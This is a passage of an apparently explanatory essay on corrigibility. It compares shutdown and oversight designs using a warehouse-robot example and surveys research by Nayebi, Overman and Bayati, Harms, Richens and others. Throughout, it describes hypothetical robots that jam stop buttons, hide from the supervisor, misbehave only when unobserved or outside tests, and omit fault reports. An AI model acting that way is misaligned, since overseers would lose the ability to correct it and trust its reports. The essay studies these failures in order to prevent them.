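Farquhar and colleagues give another example in which an agent can still respond to changes it had no reason to cause. The agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate and hold it fixed in the scoring, the agent takes the long way. If the person then falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. The agent needs to track only the person's position and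 doesn't need a model of anyone's mind.

### No incentive does not mean no influence

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. They used the new scoring to decide which recommenders to copy, so that this selection would not reward changes in users' interests. Interests drifted less than under ordinary scoring, and the recommenders were about as accurate. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, reduced the drift at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

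Even recommenders that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulation assumes that people become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it causes more drift even if it has no incentive to.

Removing an incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But an agent could radicalise someone just by showing her the articles that interest her most, if those articles also happen to be radicalising. Stability is hard to prove, though a single bad case can disprove it. The supervisor's vigilance is probably not very stable, since an indifferent robot can weaken it by taking a shorter route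 behind the tall racking.

### Whether a designer's label is enough

LCDT needs a label on the overseer's decisions, and a path-specific objective needs one on whatever the designers want to protect. For a simple stop signal, the designer can label a physical part instead, so the robot may not need to represent its overseer to avoid manipulating her.

Suppose the designer labels the relay that cuts power to the motors, and scores every action as if the relay had a 0.5 chance of cutting the power. Showing the green light and jamming the button are then worth 4 each, and doing neither is worth 5. This works better than labelling the supervisor's decision, which left the robot with a reason to jam the button. The robot can follow this rule at grade two, because the relay is just hardware and the designer has supplied the probability. The method closely resembles the version of utility indifference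 that sets the button by intervention.

But the supervisor affects the robot's work in other ways. Suppose she also writes the job list, and the green light leads her to add work worth 3 to the shift. If the designer labels only the relay, showing the light is worth 0.5 × 13 − 1 = 5.5, so the robot shows it. The robot only needs to know that longer lists follow green lights, not that the light reassures her. If the designer also labels the job list and holds it fixed in the scoring, the value of showing the light falls back to 4.

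In a closed warehouse, a careful designer might be able to label every point where people affect the robot's work, such as the button, the job list, the doors and the charger, without a psychological model. For a news app or an assistant that writes emails, almost every result depends on how people react, so the designer would have to label their beliefs and tastes directly. Farquhar and colleagues list measuring these among the unsolved difficulties, along with drawing the right diagram. A learned world model may also lack a clear place for the label. The commenter on LCDT notes that one variable might cover everything in a room, both the people and the conveyor belts.

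Labels also block helpful influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more. It would be useless if it had no incentive to change what pupils believe. Similarly, a robot whose score does not depend on anything the supervisor does would gain nothing by warning her that a shelf is about to collapse. A designer who wants such warnings has to reward them separately or leave some path through her decisions open, but the robot could also use an open path to mislead her.

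## Informing, asking and empowering people

Broad corrigibility includes duties beyond stopping. The robot should tell its overseer what matters (for example, that a shelf is unsafe), ask when it is unsure, keep its controls working and leave people able to choose. A fixed procedure can meet part of each duty, but meeting the rest depends on what the overseer knows and can do.

### A planner that finds a fault in its own sensors

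Suppose the warehouse robot's planner compares the load sensor's readings with the current drawn by the lifting motor and finds that the sensor has read 5% low since Tuesday. The robot can record this without modeling its overseer. It can write every reading and correction to a log that it can't edit, and the supervisor can read as much of the log as she likes.

If the log grows by 40,000 lines a shift and the overseer reads 20 of them at random, she has a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing the line about a sensor error. Something has to choose the lines for her. A designer could write a rule that puts any sensor error above 2% at the top, which would work for the faults the designer expected.

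A useful summary also depends on what she already knows. Suppose it has room for one item. Learning about the sensor fault would save her 50, but there is a 90% chance that an engineer has already told her, so mentioning it is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average. Learning that the battery is wearing out would save her only 10, but there is a 10% chance that she already knows, so mentioning it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The summary should therefore mention the battery, although the sensor fault is more serious. To choose between them, the robot needs an estimate of what she believes and what she could do with the news, and that estimate is a small grade-four model.

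A procedure can replace some of that estimate. The robot could keep each item at the top until somebody presses "acknowledge", so it tracks a button press rather than a belief. But she may press the button without reading the item, or read it without realising that her weight reports come from the same sensor.

Procedures do more to keep the controls working. The robot can test its stop circuit every morning and stay parked if the motors don't cut out. It can also keep a metre of floor clear around the button. But neither rule helps a supervisor who doesn't know somebody moved the button last week.

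### Five ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds several of these duties into a utility function with five parts:

1. **Deference:** the agent scores 1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** it loses up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
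3. **Truthfulness:** it scores 1 if all its messages are true of the world and its observations, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** it loses up to 1 for changing a set of other measures, such as whether its own goals are intact, compared with doing nothing.
5. **Task:** it scores the ordinary value of its work, which lies between −*B* and *B*.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores. The weights α₁ to α₅ get smaller down the list, and they must also satisfy

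α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅,  α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅,  α₄ > (2*B*/*c*)α₅,

where *c* is the size of the smallest penalty that the low-impact part can impose. These gaps are meant to ensure that good work never makes up for breaking one of the safety goals.

For the pallets, *B* is 10. If *c* is 0.5, the weights 74, 50, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy the conditions. A robot that clears the pallets without waiting loses 2 × 74 = 148 on deference. Waiting leaves the switch as it was, so the robot can't gain on switch access by acting. It could gain at most 2 × 42 + 41 + 20 = 145 on the other three parts, so it waits.

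In the off-switch game, a robot that was 99% sure it was right would bypass a supervisor who erred 2% of the time. Nayebi's agent waits for the supervisor no matter how sure it is or how often she errs, because deference is one of its goals rather than something it infers from a judgment about her. Nayebi proves this for one round of the partially observable off-switch game, in which the human and the agent have different information. Deferring to a bad decision can still do harm. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can leave the human worse off, and the guarantee of a net benefit assumes that the human is vigilant.

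A further theorem extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents with the same goals. It bounds the chance of a violation when the agent has learned its goals imperfectly, but its conditions are very demanding. In a 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi requires the safety margin for each of three goals to exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅) × γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount on the next round. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, while the conditions on the weights make the sum in brackets more than 4.5α₄. Together these imply that γ is below 0.1. The theorem therefore covers only agents that give the next round less than a tenth of the weight of the current one. Such an agent is almost myopic, so it would have little reason to protect its future anyway.

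The 2026 version also changes what "doing nothing" means. The 2025 version compared the robot's action with a world in which nothing changed, which could give the robot a reason to stop an engineer from removing the switch for repair. The 2026 version compares the action with what would have happened without it. This is an improvement, but it requires forecasting what people would have done, which Nayebi suggests separate monitors could estimate.

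Apart from that forecast, the safety goals require little knowledge of people. Deference is a step in a protocol where the robot proposes an action and waits for a signal. Switch access concerns hardware. Truthfulness depends on whether the robot's messages match the world, not on what the listener comes to believe. A robot at grade two could represent all three goals.

A robot that finds the sensor fault and sends no message has sent nothing false, so it gets the full score for truthfulness. Nayebi expects the low-impact goal to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, and to penalise an agent that proposes a flawed sensor. But this fault was already there and would remain if the robot did nothing, so only the task goal, which has the smallest weight, could give the robot a reason to report it.

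### Deciding when to ask

Nayebi's agent waits for approval before every action. A supervisor who received 500 requests a shift would probably stop reading them carefully. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies how an agent could learn to ask only when it matters.

In the game, an existing policy proposes an action at each step. The agent either carries it out ("play") or defers ("ask"), and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The proposal can change only if the agent asks and the human oversees, in which case she can keep it, replace it or shut the system down. She can't override an agent that plays, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask.

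Overman and Bayati's main theorem assumes that the human and the agent are in a Markov potential game, where a single function Φ captures what either player gains by changing its own policy. Each player's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy. The theorem also assumes that the human's extra term doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking.

Suppose the agent does better by playing than by asking in some situation. The human's policy is the same either way, so the agent's whole gain comes from a rise in Φ. That rise adds the same amount to the human's value, and her extra term doesn't fall, so she can't end up worse off.

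This comes close to assuming the conclusion. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, so whatever benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as specifications for a designer to meet. They also calculate that if each player's reward differs from a shared one by up to κ at each step, a switch from asking to playing that benefits the agent can leave the human worse off by as much as 4κ/(1 − γ). If κ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, that loss is 4, or 40 times the penalty for asking one question in their first experiment.

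In that experiment, both players lost 50 for an unsafe action, 0.1 when the agent asked and 0.1 when the human oversaw. If the human's correction always avoids the danger and has no other downside, asking and overseeing are worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

After the agent had learned an efficient route across a grid, the researchers added lava in three places along it. The simulated human could recognise a dangerous move but didn't know the way to the goal, so her corrections were random safe moves. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, and the players ended up asking and overseeing 28.2% of the time.

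The researchers then tested language models on 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or payment services. In one, a user asks it to place a first trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance without giving an amount or saying whether to buy or sell. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter model played the assistant and another played the human. After training, the assistant asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the copy playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

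These results show that two learners can coordinate when they share a reward and someone has already marked the risky steps. The results are weaker evidence about real supervisors, who aren't trained on the robot's reward. Overman and Bayati leave tests with people to future work.

An agent can learn when to ask without representing its supervisor, but what it learns will depend on how often she checks its requests. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe step carries a penalty of 50, asking carries a penalty of 0.1, and the supervisor checks a share *q* of requests. Asking prevents an average loss of 0.1 × *q* × 50 = 5*q*, so the agent will stop asking if *q* falls below 2%. A supervisor who approves everything without looking would train it not to ask.

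Asking also helps only when the robot has doubts. Until it discovers the sensor fault, the robot reads a 510 kg load as about 485 kg, so if the limit is 500 kg, it sees no reason to ask. A fixed rule to ask whenever two measurements disagree would catch this fault without requiring any knowledge of the supervisor.

### Measuring what a person can still do

A robot could inform its supervisor fully and ask permission at every step, yet still leave her with fewer real options each week. Empowerment is one way to measure this. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trace the term to a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and later states of the world:

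*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′).

Here *A* is the person's action and *S*′ is a later state. The mutual information *I* measures, in bits, how much the action reveals about the state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions available to her. If she has *n* actions available and each reliably leads to a different state, her empowerment is log₂ *n*.

Suppose the supervisor can leave the robot alone, stop it, send it to aisle 1 or send it to aisle 2. The four choices lead to four different states, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the robot jams the stop button, pressing it has the same result as leaving the robot alone, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore have a reason to keep the button working, even if it didn't know when or why she might want to press it.

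But the measure treats all states alike. If the robot jammed the stop button but gave her a switch that turned on a blue lamp, and she could still make only one choice at a time, her empowerment would return to 2 bits. To prefer the button to the lamp, the robot needs a list of the states that matter. A designer can write such a list for a warehouse, but in an unfamiliar setting the robot would have to work out what people care about.

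The measure also doesn't depend on what the supervisor knows. A button she has never heard of counts as much as one she uses every day, so the robot gains nothing by telling her about it. Empowerment therefore protects her controls better than it protects her vigilance. If the robot persuaded her never to press the stop button, her empowerment would stay at 2 bits, because she *could* still press it.

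Channel capacity is also hard to calculate. According to Heitzig and Potham, Du and colleagues (2020) substitute a simpler quantity, the variance of the final states that a random policy reaches. Myers and colleagues (2024) aim to assist people without inferring their rewards. They use contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs of data from mismatched ones. Such methods model what the person can do instead of what she wants, so the robot still needs a model of which actions are open to her and what tends to follow from them.

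A ban on human models might allow a robot to estimate what its supervisor can do if a designer listed the supervisor's controls and the robot learned only their physical effects. Allowing the estimate would be harder to defend if the robot learned her options by watching her. Heitzig and Potham's proposal to maximise *long-term* human power is even harder to reconcile with a ban, because what the supervisor can achieve by next month depends on what she and other people do in the meantime. The robot's world model therefore has to include some account of their behaviour.

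*Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* applies the idea to correction. It measures the greatest possible mutual information between the human's policy and the AI's policy at a later time. If the supervisor's actions today could make tomorrow's robot follow any of eight policies, the measure would be 3 bits. If nothing she did could change the robot, the measure would be zero. The definition doesn't assume that either player is maximising a payoff, so nobody has to specify what she wants. But it counts corrections she could make even if she doesn't know how to make them.

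### Letting the overseer's preferences do the work

Other researchers accept a model of the overseer but argue that it can be quite crude. Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, wants AI systems to help people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does, clarify their own preferences and remain in control of their resources. He expects an "act-based" agent to do all this if people want it to. Such an agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including those about the agent's own behaviour. It turns off when she presses the button because she prefers that at that moment, so it doesn't need compensated utilities or an inference about whether its plan was bad.

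Christiano argues that an agent doesn't need a very accurate model to predict that people want a robot to stop when they press its off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Yudkowsky objects that this seems easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replies that judging whether a described plan misleads somebody is objectively easier than inventing a subtle deception, so an agent that can invent the deception should also be able to make the judgement.

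This reply is convincing for plans that an agent chooses *because* they mislead, the case Christiano has in mind, but less convincing for influence that an agent finds by trial and error. The supervisor would probably approve of "take the route behind the tall racking, which saves ten seconds". She would object only if the description added that she could no longer see the robot, and an agent might not know that this mattered.

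He also argues that a corrigible agent doesn't have to start out perfect. Even with a rough idea of what its overseer wants, an agent can predict that she would want that idea improved, so it will help her correct it and will build successors that do the same. He calls this a broad basin of attraction. Carey's faulty robot had no such tendency, because its wrong formula led it to dismiss an order as a slip. Christiano thinks that agents built to share people's long-term values are fragile in the same way, since a small error can turn them into adversaries. He thinks people's wish to be obeyed now is much easier to predict. He concedes that a learned predictor might fail in unfamiliar situations, and that learned corrigibility is not adequate protection against that.

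### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, doubts that training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences will automatically make it corrigible. Harms proposes "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), which makes corrigibility the agent's only top-level goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. The work that people want done then matters to the agent only because they asked for it.

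In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (CAST), Potham and Harms (2025) describe the agent's single goal as empowering a designated person or group, the principal, to understand, guide and correct it. The principal is an overseer in the sense used here. The duties of informing, asking and keeping controls working all follow from this goal. The agent should volunteer its uncertainties and possible flaws, and seek advice before an irreversible or ambiguous step. A CAST robot that found the sensor fault would report it even if nobody had written a rule about sensors.

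Their examples show how much of this reasoning depends on understanding people. In one, an agent notices an open refrigerator. If it closes the door by mistake, the principal can still open it later and let the food warm up, whereas food left out of the cold by mistake may spoil for good. The agent therefore closes the door, a choice that depends mostly on which mistake is reversible. It then tells the principal in case she had an urgent reason for leaving the door open, which requires seeing her as someone who has reasons.

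In another example, the principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent donates the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as not corrigible, because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's control. They say the same of an agent that refuses an order to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. They want legal and technical safeguards against misuse, including limits that would hold whatever the principal commanded. Those limits seem necessary, but an agent with them built in no longer has quite a single goal.

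CAST needs a grade-four model, and Potham and Harms plan for one. They propose comparing several places to store the agent's understanding of its principal, including the conversation history, a written prompt, the network's weights and an external memory. They would test each for accuracy, stability, ease of updating and resistance to manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation applies fully here. CAST protects against manipulation by giving the agent no other goal for which misleading its principal would be useful, so this protection depends on training the agent's one goal correctly.

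Harms is cautious about whether this is possible. He expected an almost corrigible agent to help people make it more corrigible, but he saw reasons it might become *less* corrigible as it learned. He later added that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically had "failed catastrophically", and that the basin of attraction picture also had a serious flaw. There is little experimental evidence either way. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Harms noted that almost nobody had followed up the idea with benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers.

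Harms criticises leading AI companies for training models towards a mixture of goals, such as being helpful, harmless and honest, in which correction has no special priority. Nayebi makes a similar complaint about training on human feedback and about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles. Both methods merge all the norms into one learned score, so they don't guarantee that obeying the off switch will outweigh doing the task well when the two conflict. Harms would remove the competing goals, whereas Nayebi would rank them. Harms's remedy requires no new kind of knowledge from a language model, which has already learned about people from human text. A system barred from modelling humans could adopt only something like Nayebi's remedy, and would need separate rules about what to report.

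## Whether a capable planner will infer its overseers anyway

A ban on human models can fail even if designers never show the system human-made text or images. People still choose its tasks, arrange its surroundings and send its stop signal. A good planner learns whatever patterns help it predict the results of its actions, and its overseers cause some of those patterns.

### Traces of people in tasks and surroundings

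Kumar and Garrabrant concede in *Thoughts on Human Models* that tasks can contain implicit human models. In their example, a transit system for human passengers is hard to specify without describing the passengers. A specification might include seat width, handrail height and a peak in journeys at eight in the morning. Puzzles carry less information about people, but they still carry some about their designers, especially if the designers meant them to stand in for practical human problems.

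A system's surroundings can also reveal what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, and have left it roughly as they like it. In one of their examples, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in its path. The vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so the robot infers that she cares about it.

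Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times and could choose each time between two equally short routes, one of which would have broken the vase. If she didn't care, she would have had a 0.5¹⁰ chance, or about 1 in 1,000, of taking the harmless route every time. If she did care, the vase would almost certainly have survived. A robot that started with even odds should now be about 99.9% sure that she cares.

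For each candidate reward function, Shah and colleagues' method adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions that would have left the room as the robot finds it, then picks the function with the highest total. In their test, the robot walked around the vase although nobody had given it a penalty for breaking one. In another room, it broke a vase far from any route Alice would have taken, because that vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it.

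This is good evidence that the information is there, but not that a system under a ban would extract it. The method begins with a model of a person who tends to choose actions with higher reward, and the researchers also supplied a list of relevant features and the rules by which the world changes. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned components to extend the method to harder tasks, and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot. But it still assumed that someone acting purposefully had produced the snapshot. A robot that didn't assume this might learn only that vases in this building are usually whole.

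### Twenty stops in office hours

The stop signal gives the robot more direct evidence. Suppose the warehouse robot works all 168 hours of the week and records only the times at which its motors lose power. All 20 stops so far fall within the same 40 hours, from nine to five on weekdays. If a stop were equally likely at any hour, the probability of this would be

(40/168)²⁰ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹³,

or about 3 in 10 trillion. The robot might have found the pattern only by searching for one. But even if it had checked a million different 40-hour timetables, the probability that any of them would fit by chance is at most about 1 in 3 million.

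The robot can therefore conclude that something connected to its power supply is active during office hours. This could be a person, a timer, or a machine next door that overloads the circuit on working days. More records would help to distinguish these explanations. For example, a simple timer would still stop the robot on public holidays. If stops often came seconds after a pallet started to lean, but only when the pallet was visible from one corner of the building, there would probably be a camera or a person in that corner.

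A timetable is much simpler than a model of a mind. The robot could store it as 168 numbers, one for each hour of the week, and these would be a grade-three forecast. It couldn't use them to predict what the supervisor would do if she learned that the leaning pallet was empty. For that, it would need the idea of a hidden cause that observes some things, misses others and acts to bring about particular results. A learner that favours simple explanations might reach this idea, because it would replace a long list of separate patterns. It would need enough varied data for the idea to be simpler than the list, and 20 times of day are too few.

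A timetable can still undermine oversight, as the forecast did when it sent the robot behind the tall racking. Suppose the robot moves 10 crates per trip with a normal load and 12 with a load that strains the racking. During office hours, the supervisor stops half of the overloaded trips before they move any crates, so overloading averages 6 crates per trip by day and 12 at night. A robot that maximises crates would therefore carry normal loads by day and overload at night, and the supervisor would see only the normal loads.

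### What the world-model theorems prove

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) explains that the good-regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) shows only that some optimal controller gives a fixed response to each state of the system, and that response could be the same for every state. Many people take the theorem to prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. That reading makes it one of the theorems that seem to imply that no capable agent could remain ignorant of its overseers.

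They prove a stronger result of their own. If an agent performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its choices must contain an approximate causal model of that environment, a description of what causes what and with what probability. Their proof recovers this model by finding the points at which the agent's choice changes.

For example, suppose a robot must load either a covered cart, worth 1 if it rains and 0 if not, or an open cart, worth 1 if it stays dry and 0 if not. It normally rains on 20% of days. An experimenter tells the robot that she will make it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2, which reaches 0.5 when *q* is 0.375. A robot that always chooses well will switch to the covered cart at that point. Anyone who sees where it switches can calculate that the normal chance of rain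 is 20%, even if the robot doesn't store that number anywhere.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must perform well after a wide range of changes to every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe. The proof assumes that it knows what has changed.
- Its decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Forecasting and diagnosis meet this condition, but moving crates does not. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result to sequences of decisions that do have such effects.
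- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves.
- The environment must not be one of a few finely balanced exceptions.

The recovered model covers only the causes of the agent's utility. If the supervisor has no influence on which cart is better, the robot can choose perfectly without modeling her. If her button presses reduce the value of its work, she is one of those causes, and to perform well however her habits change, the robot would have to model how they affect the button. But the theorem doesn't specify how detailed its model of her must be. A single variable with the values "busy" and "not busy" might be enough.

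Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent receives goals with up to *n* steps, such as "reach the charger, then aisle 4". For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. Let *P* be the probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. Anyone who can question the agent can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

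√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

They do this by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, an agent that has to run a conveyor 100 times might first have to commit to either the goal that the belt jams at most *k* times or the goal that it jams more than *k* times. The value of *k* at which its choice flips reveals how often it should expect the belt to jam. Richens and colleagues tested a simpler procedure in a random environment with 20 states and recovered a fairly accurate model, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

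Suppose *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1. For an event with a probability of 0.2, the error is at most 0.06. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error is at most about 0.005, five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions while treating very rare stops as if they never happened.

### Do the theorems cover overseers?

Two of the conditions fit overseers badly. A permanently shut-down robot can't reach any other state, and a robot can't see what its supervisor believes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirement that the agent see the whole state, and also covers agents that choose at random. But the goals in the proof still refer to the true state of the world. Cifuentes notes that if they referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without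 knowing the underlying world.

This distinction matters for a ban. To reliably achieve goals such as "make the supervisor believe that the shelf is safe," an agent must know something about how its actions affect her beliefs. It may not need that knowledge if its goals involve only crates and sensor readings.

Limiting a planner's tasks also limits how much it must model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that good planning over a restricted set of actions implies an accurate model of only those actions. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much information good performance requires, starting from the fact that a given policy is optimal in only some environments. If a policy were optimal in one of 1,024 equally likely environments, knowing that it was optimal would provide 10 bits of information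 about the environment. But if the same way of stacking crates is best under every possible supervisor, knowing that it is best provides no information about the supervisor.

The theorems don't prove that every capable planner will infer its overseers, because a planner has to learn about them only if its success depends on them, and only in as much detail as that success requires. A robot in a closed warehouse might need to learn only roughly how often the button is pressed. An assistant that negotiates by email would need to learn a great deal about what people believe and want.

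Some shutdown designs reduce this need further. A robot with utility indifference calculated by intervention would make the same choices whether the supervisor pressed the button daily or never, so nobody could work out her habits from those choices. Richens and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent's choices need not reveal anything about the environment's probabilities if all its goals concern only the next step. A working day is much longer than one step, so the result doesn't directly cover the one-day robot.

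However, an agent can learn more than its tasks require. If designers train a robot to predict everything its sensors will record, it will probably learn the office hours even if no task depends on them. The theorems set a minimum on what a capable agent's choices must contain, so they don't provide the upper limit on what the agent learns that a ban would require. Richens and colleagues add that their result doesn't establish whether an agent uses the model in its policy, for example to plan.

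### Removing knowledge from training data

Designers could instead try to keep information about people out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a narrower subject, biology that might help somebody make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The strictest version of their filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a second model to return some harmless documents in the last stage of training.

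The filtered models learned little about the removed subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They were also hard to teach the subject afterwards, even with up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). But they could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. Similarly, a robot that had learned nothing about people in training might learn a great deal about them from a week of its own logs.

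Filtering people out of training data would also be much harder than filtering out one branch of biology. People wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from, and even a repair manual shows what its readers can reach, see and misunderstand. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. That approach seems more promising for a warehouse robot than for a system that has to follow instructions in ordinary language.

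A model may also reconstruct a fact that a filter has removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 km away. No single document identified the hidden city, but the model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about the food there. In another task, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether a coin was biased. The models did this without written reasoning and without seeing the training examples again.

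The coin task resembles learning how often a button is pressed. Identifying Paris is closer to recognising an overseer, but the model already knew about Paris and only had to match it to the distances. A system that had never learned about people would have nothing to match the stops to, and would have to invent the idea of an overseer. The ability was also unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures. These models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current systems can infer. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which language models correctly described the behaviour they were being trained to show, which is already information about what their trainers wanted.

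Recognising a test is another way to learn about overseers, since it means inferring that somebody is checking. The language models that judged Biyani and colleagues' transcripts could draw on what they had learned from human text, but a robot could learn to tell tests from real work without knowing anything about people. Suppose every practice load weighs 500 kg, while real loads vary. The robot could learn that careless stacking gets it stopped only on days when all the loads weigh the same. It might then stack carelessly only when the loads vary, much as the policies Langlois and Everitt trained with evolution strategies misbehaved only in the real task.

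### Which shutdown designs survive a leak

The ignorance route to shutdown, which Dable-Heath and colleagues credit to a 2018 paper by Everitt and Hutter, fails once the agent learns about its switch. The crate-maximising robot from the first example will jam its button once it understands what a press does and estimates the chance of one at more than 4%, because a press loses it 50 crates and jamming the button loses it 2. It doesn't need to know that its supervisor is a person. If she stops 20% of shifts, there is an 89% chance that the robot will see at least one press within ten shifts.

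Other designs respond differently as the robot learns more.

| What keeps the robot from resisting | If it learns when stops happen | If it also learns why people stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the switch | It has a motive to disable the switch | It can also try to talk people out of pressing it |
| Indifference, calculated by intervention | Its ranking of plans stays the same | It still gains nothing by preventing a stop, but may influence people for other benefits |
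| Indifference, calculated by conditioning | It may overvalue plans whose failures lead to stops | It can find more plans of this kind |
| Q-learning that ignores interruptions | Its table stays the same | Its table stays the same, but a planner built on top of it might resist |
| Neutrality about the time of shutdown | It won't give anything up to change that time | The same, if training has made it fully neutral |
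| A short horizon | It has no motive to prevent stops that come after the horizon | It may try to influence anyone whose approval it needs now |

Indifference also makes the robot easier to audit when it knows the supervisor's timetable. When indifference is calculated by intervention, the robot that can strain the racking assigns an overloaded trip a value of 12 crates both by day and at night. It therefore overloads while the supervisor is watching, and she can stop it and have an engineer change its goal. The crate-maximising robot would have carried only normal loads while she watched.

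None of these designs is completely safe against a leak. The more a robot learns, the more easily it can find their known gaps, such as a green light that brings it a longer job list or an action that both disables the switch and helps with its work.

A designer can still use the robot's ignorance as an extra precaution, for example by installing a second switch that the robot has no information about. This switch might work if the robot's indifference turned out to be faulty. But each use would give the robot evidence that the switch exists, so it would probably be most reliable the first time.

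Language models already know a great deal about people and shutdown, so Cullen and colleagues' tests give some evidence about designs that don't depend on keeping the system ignorant of them. Training these models for neutrality had some effect, but far too little for a designer to rely on.
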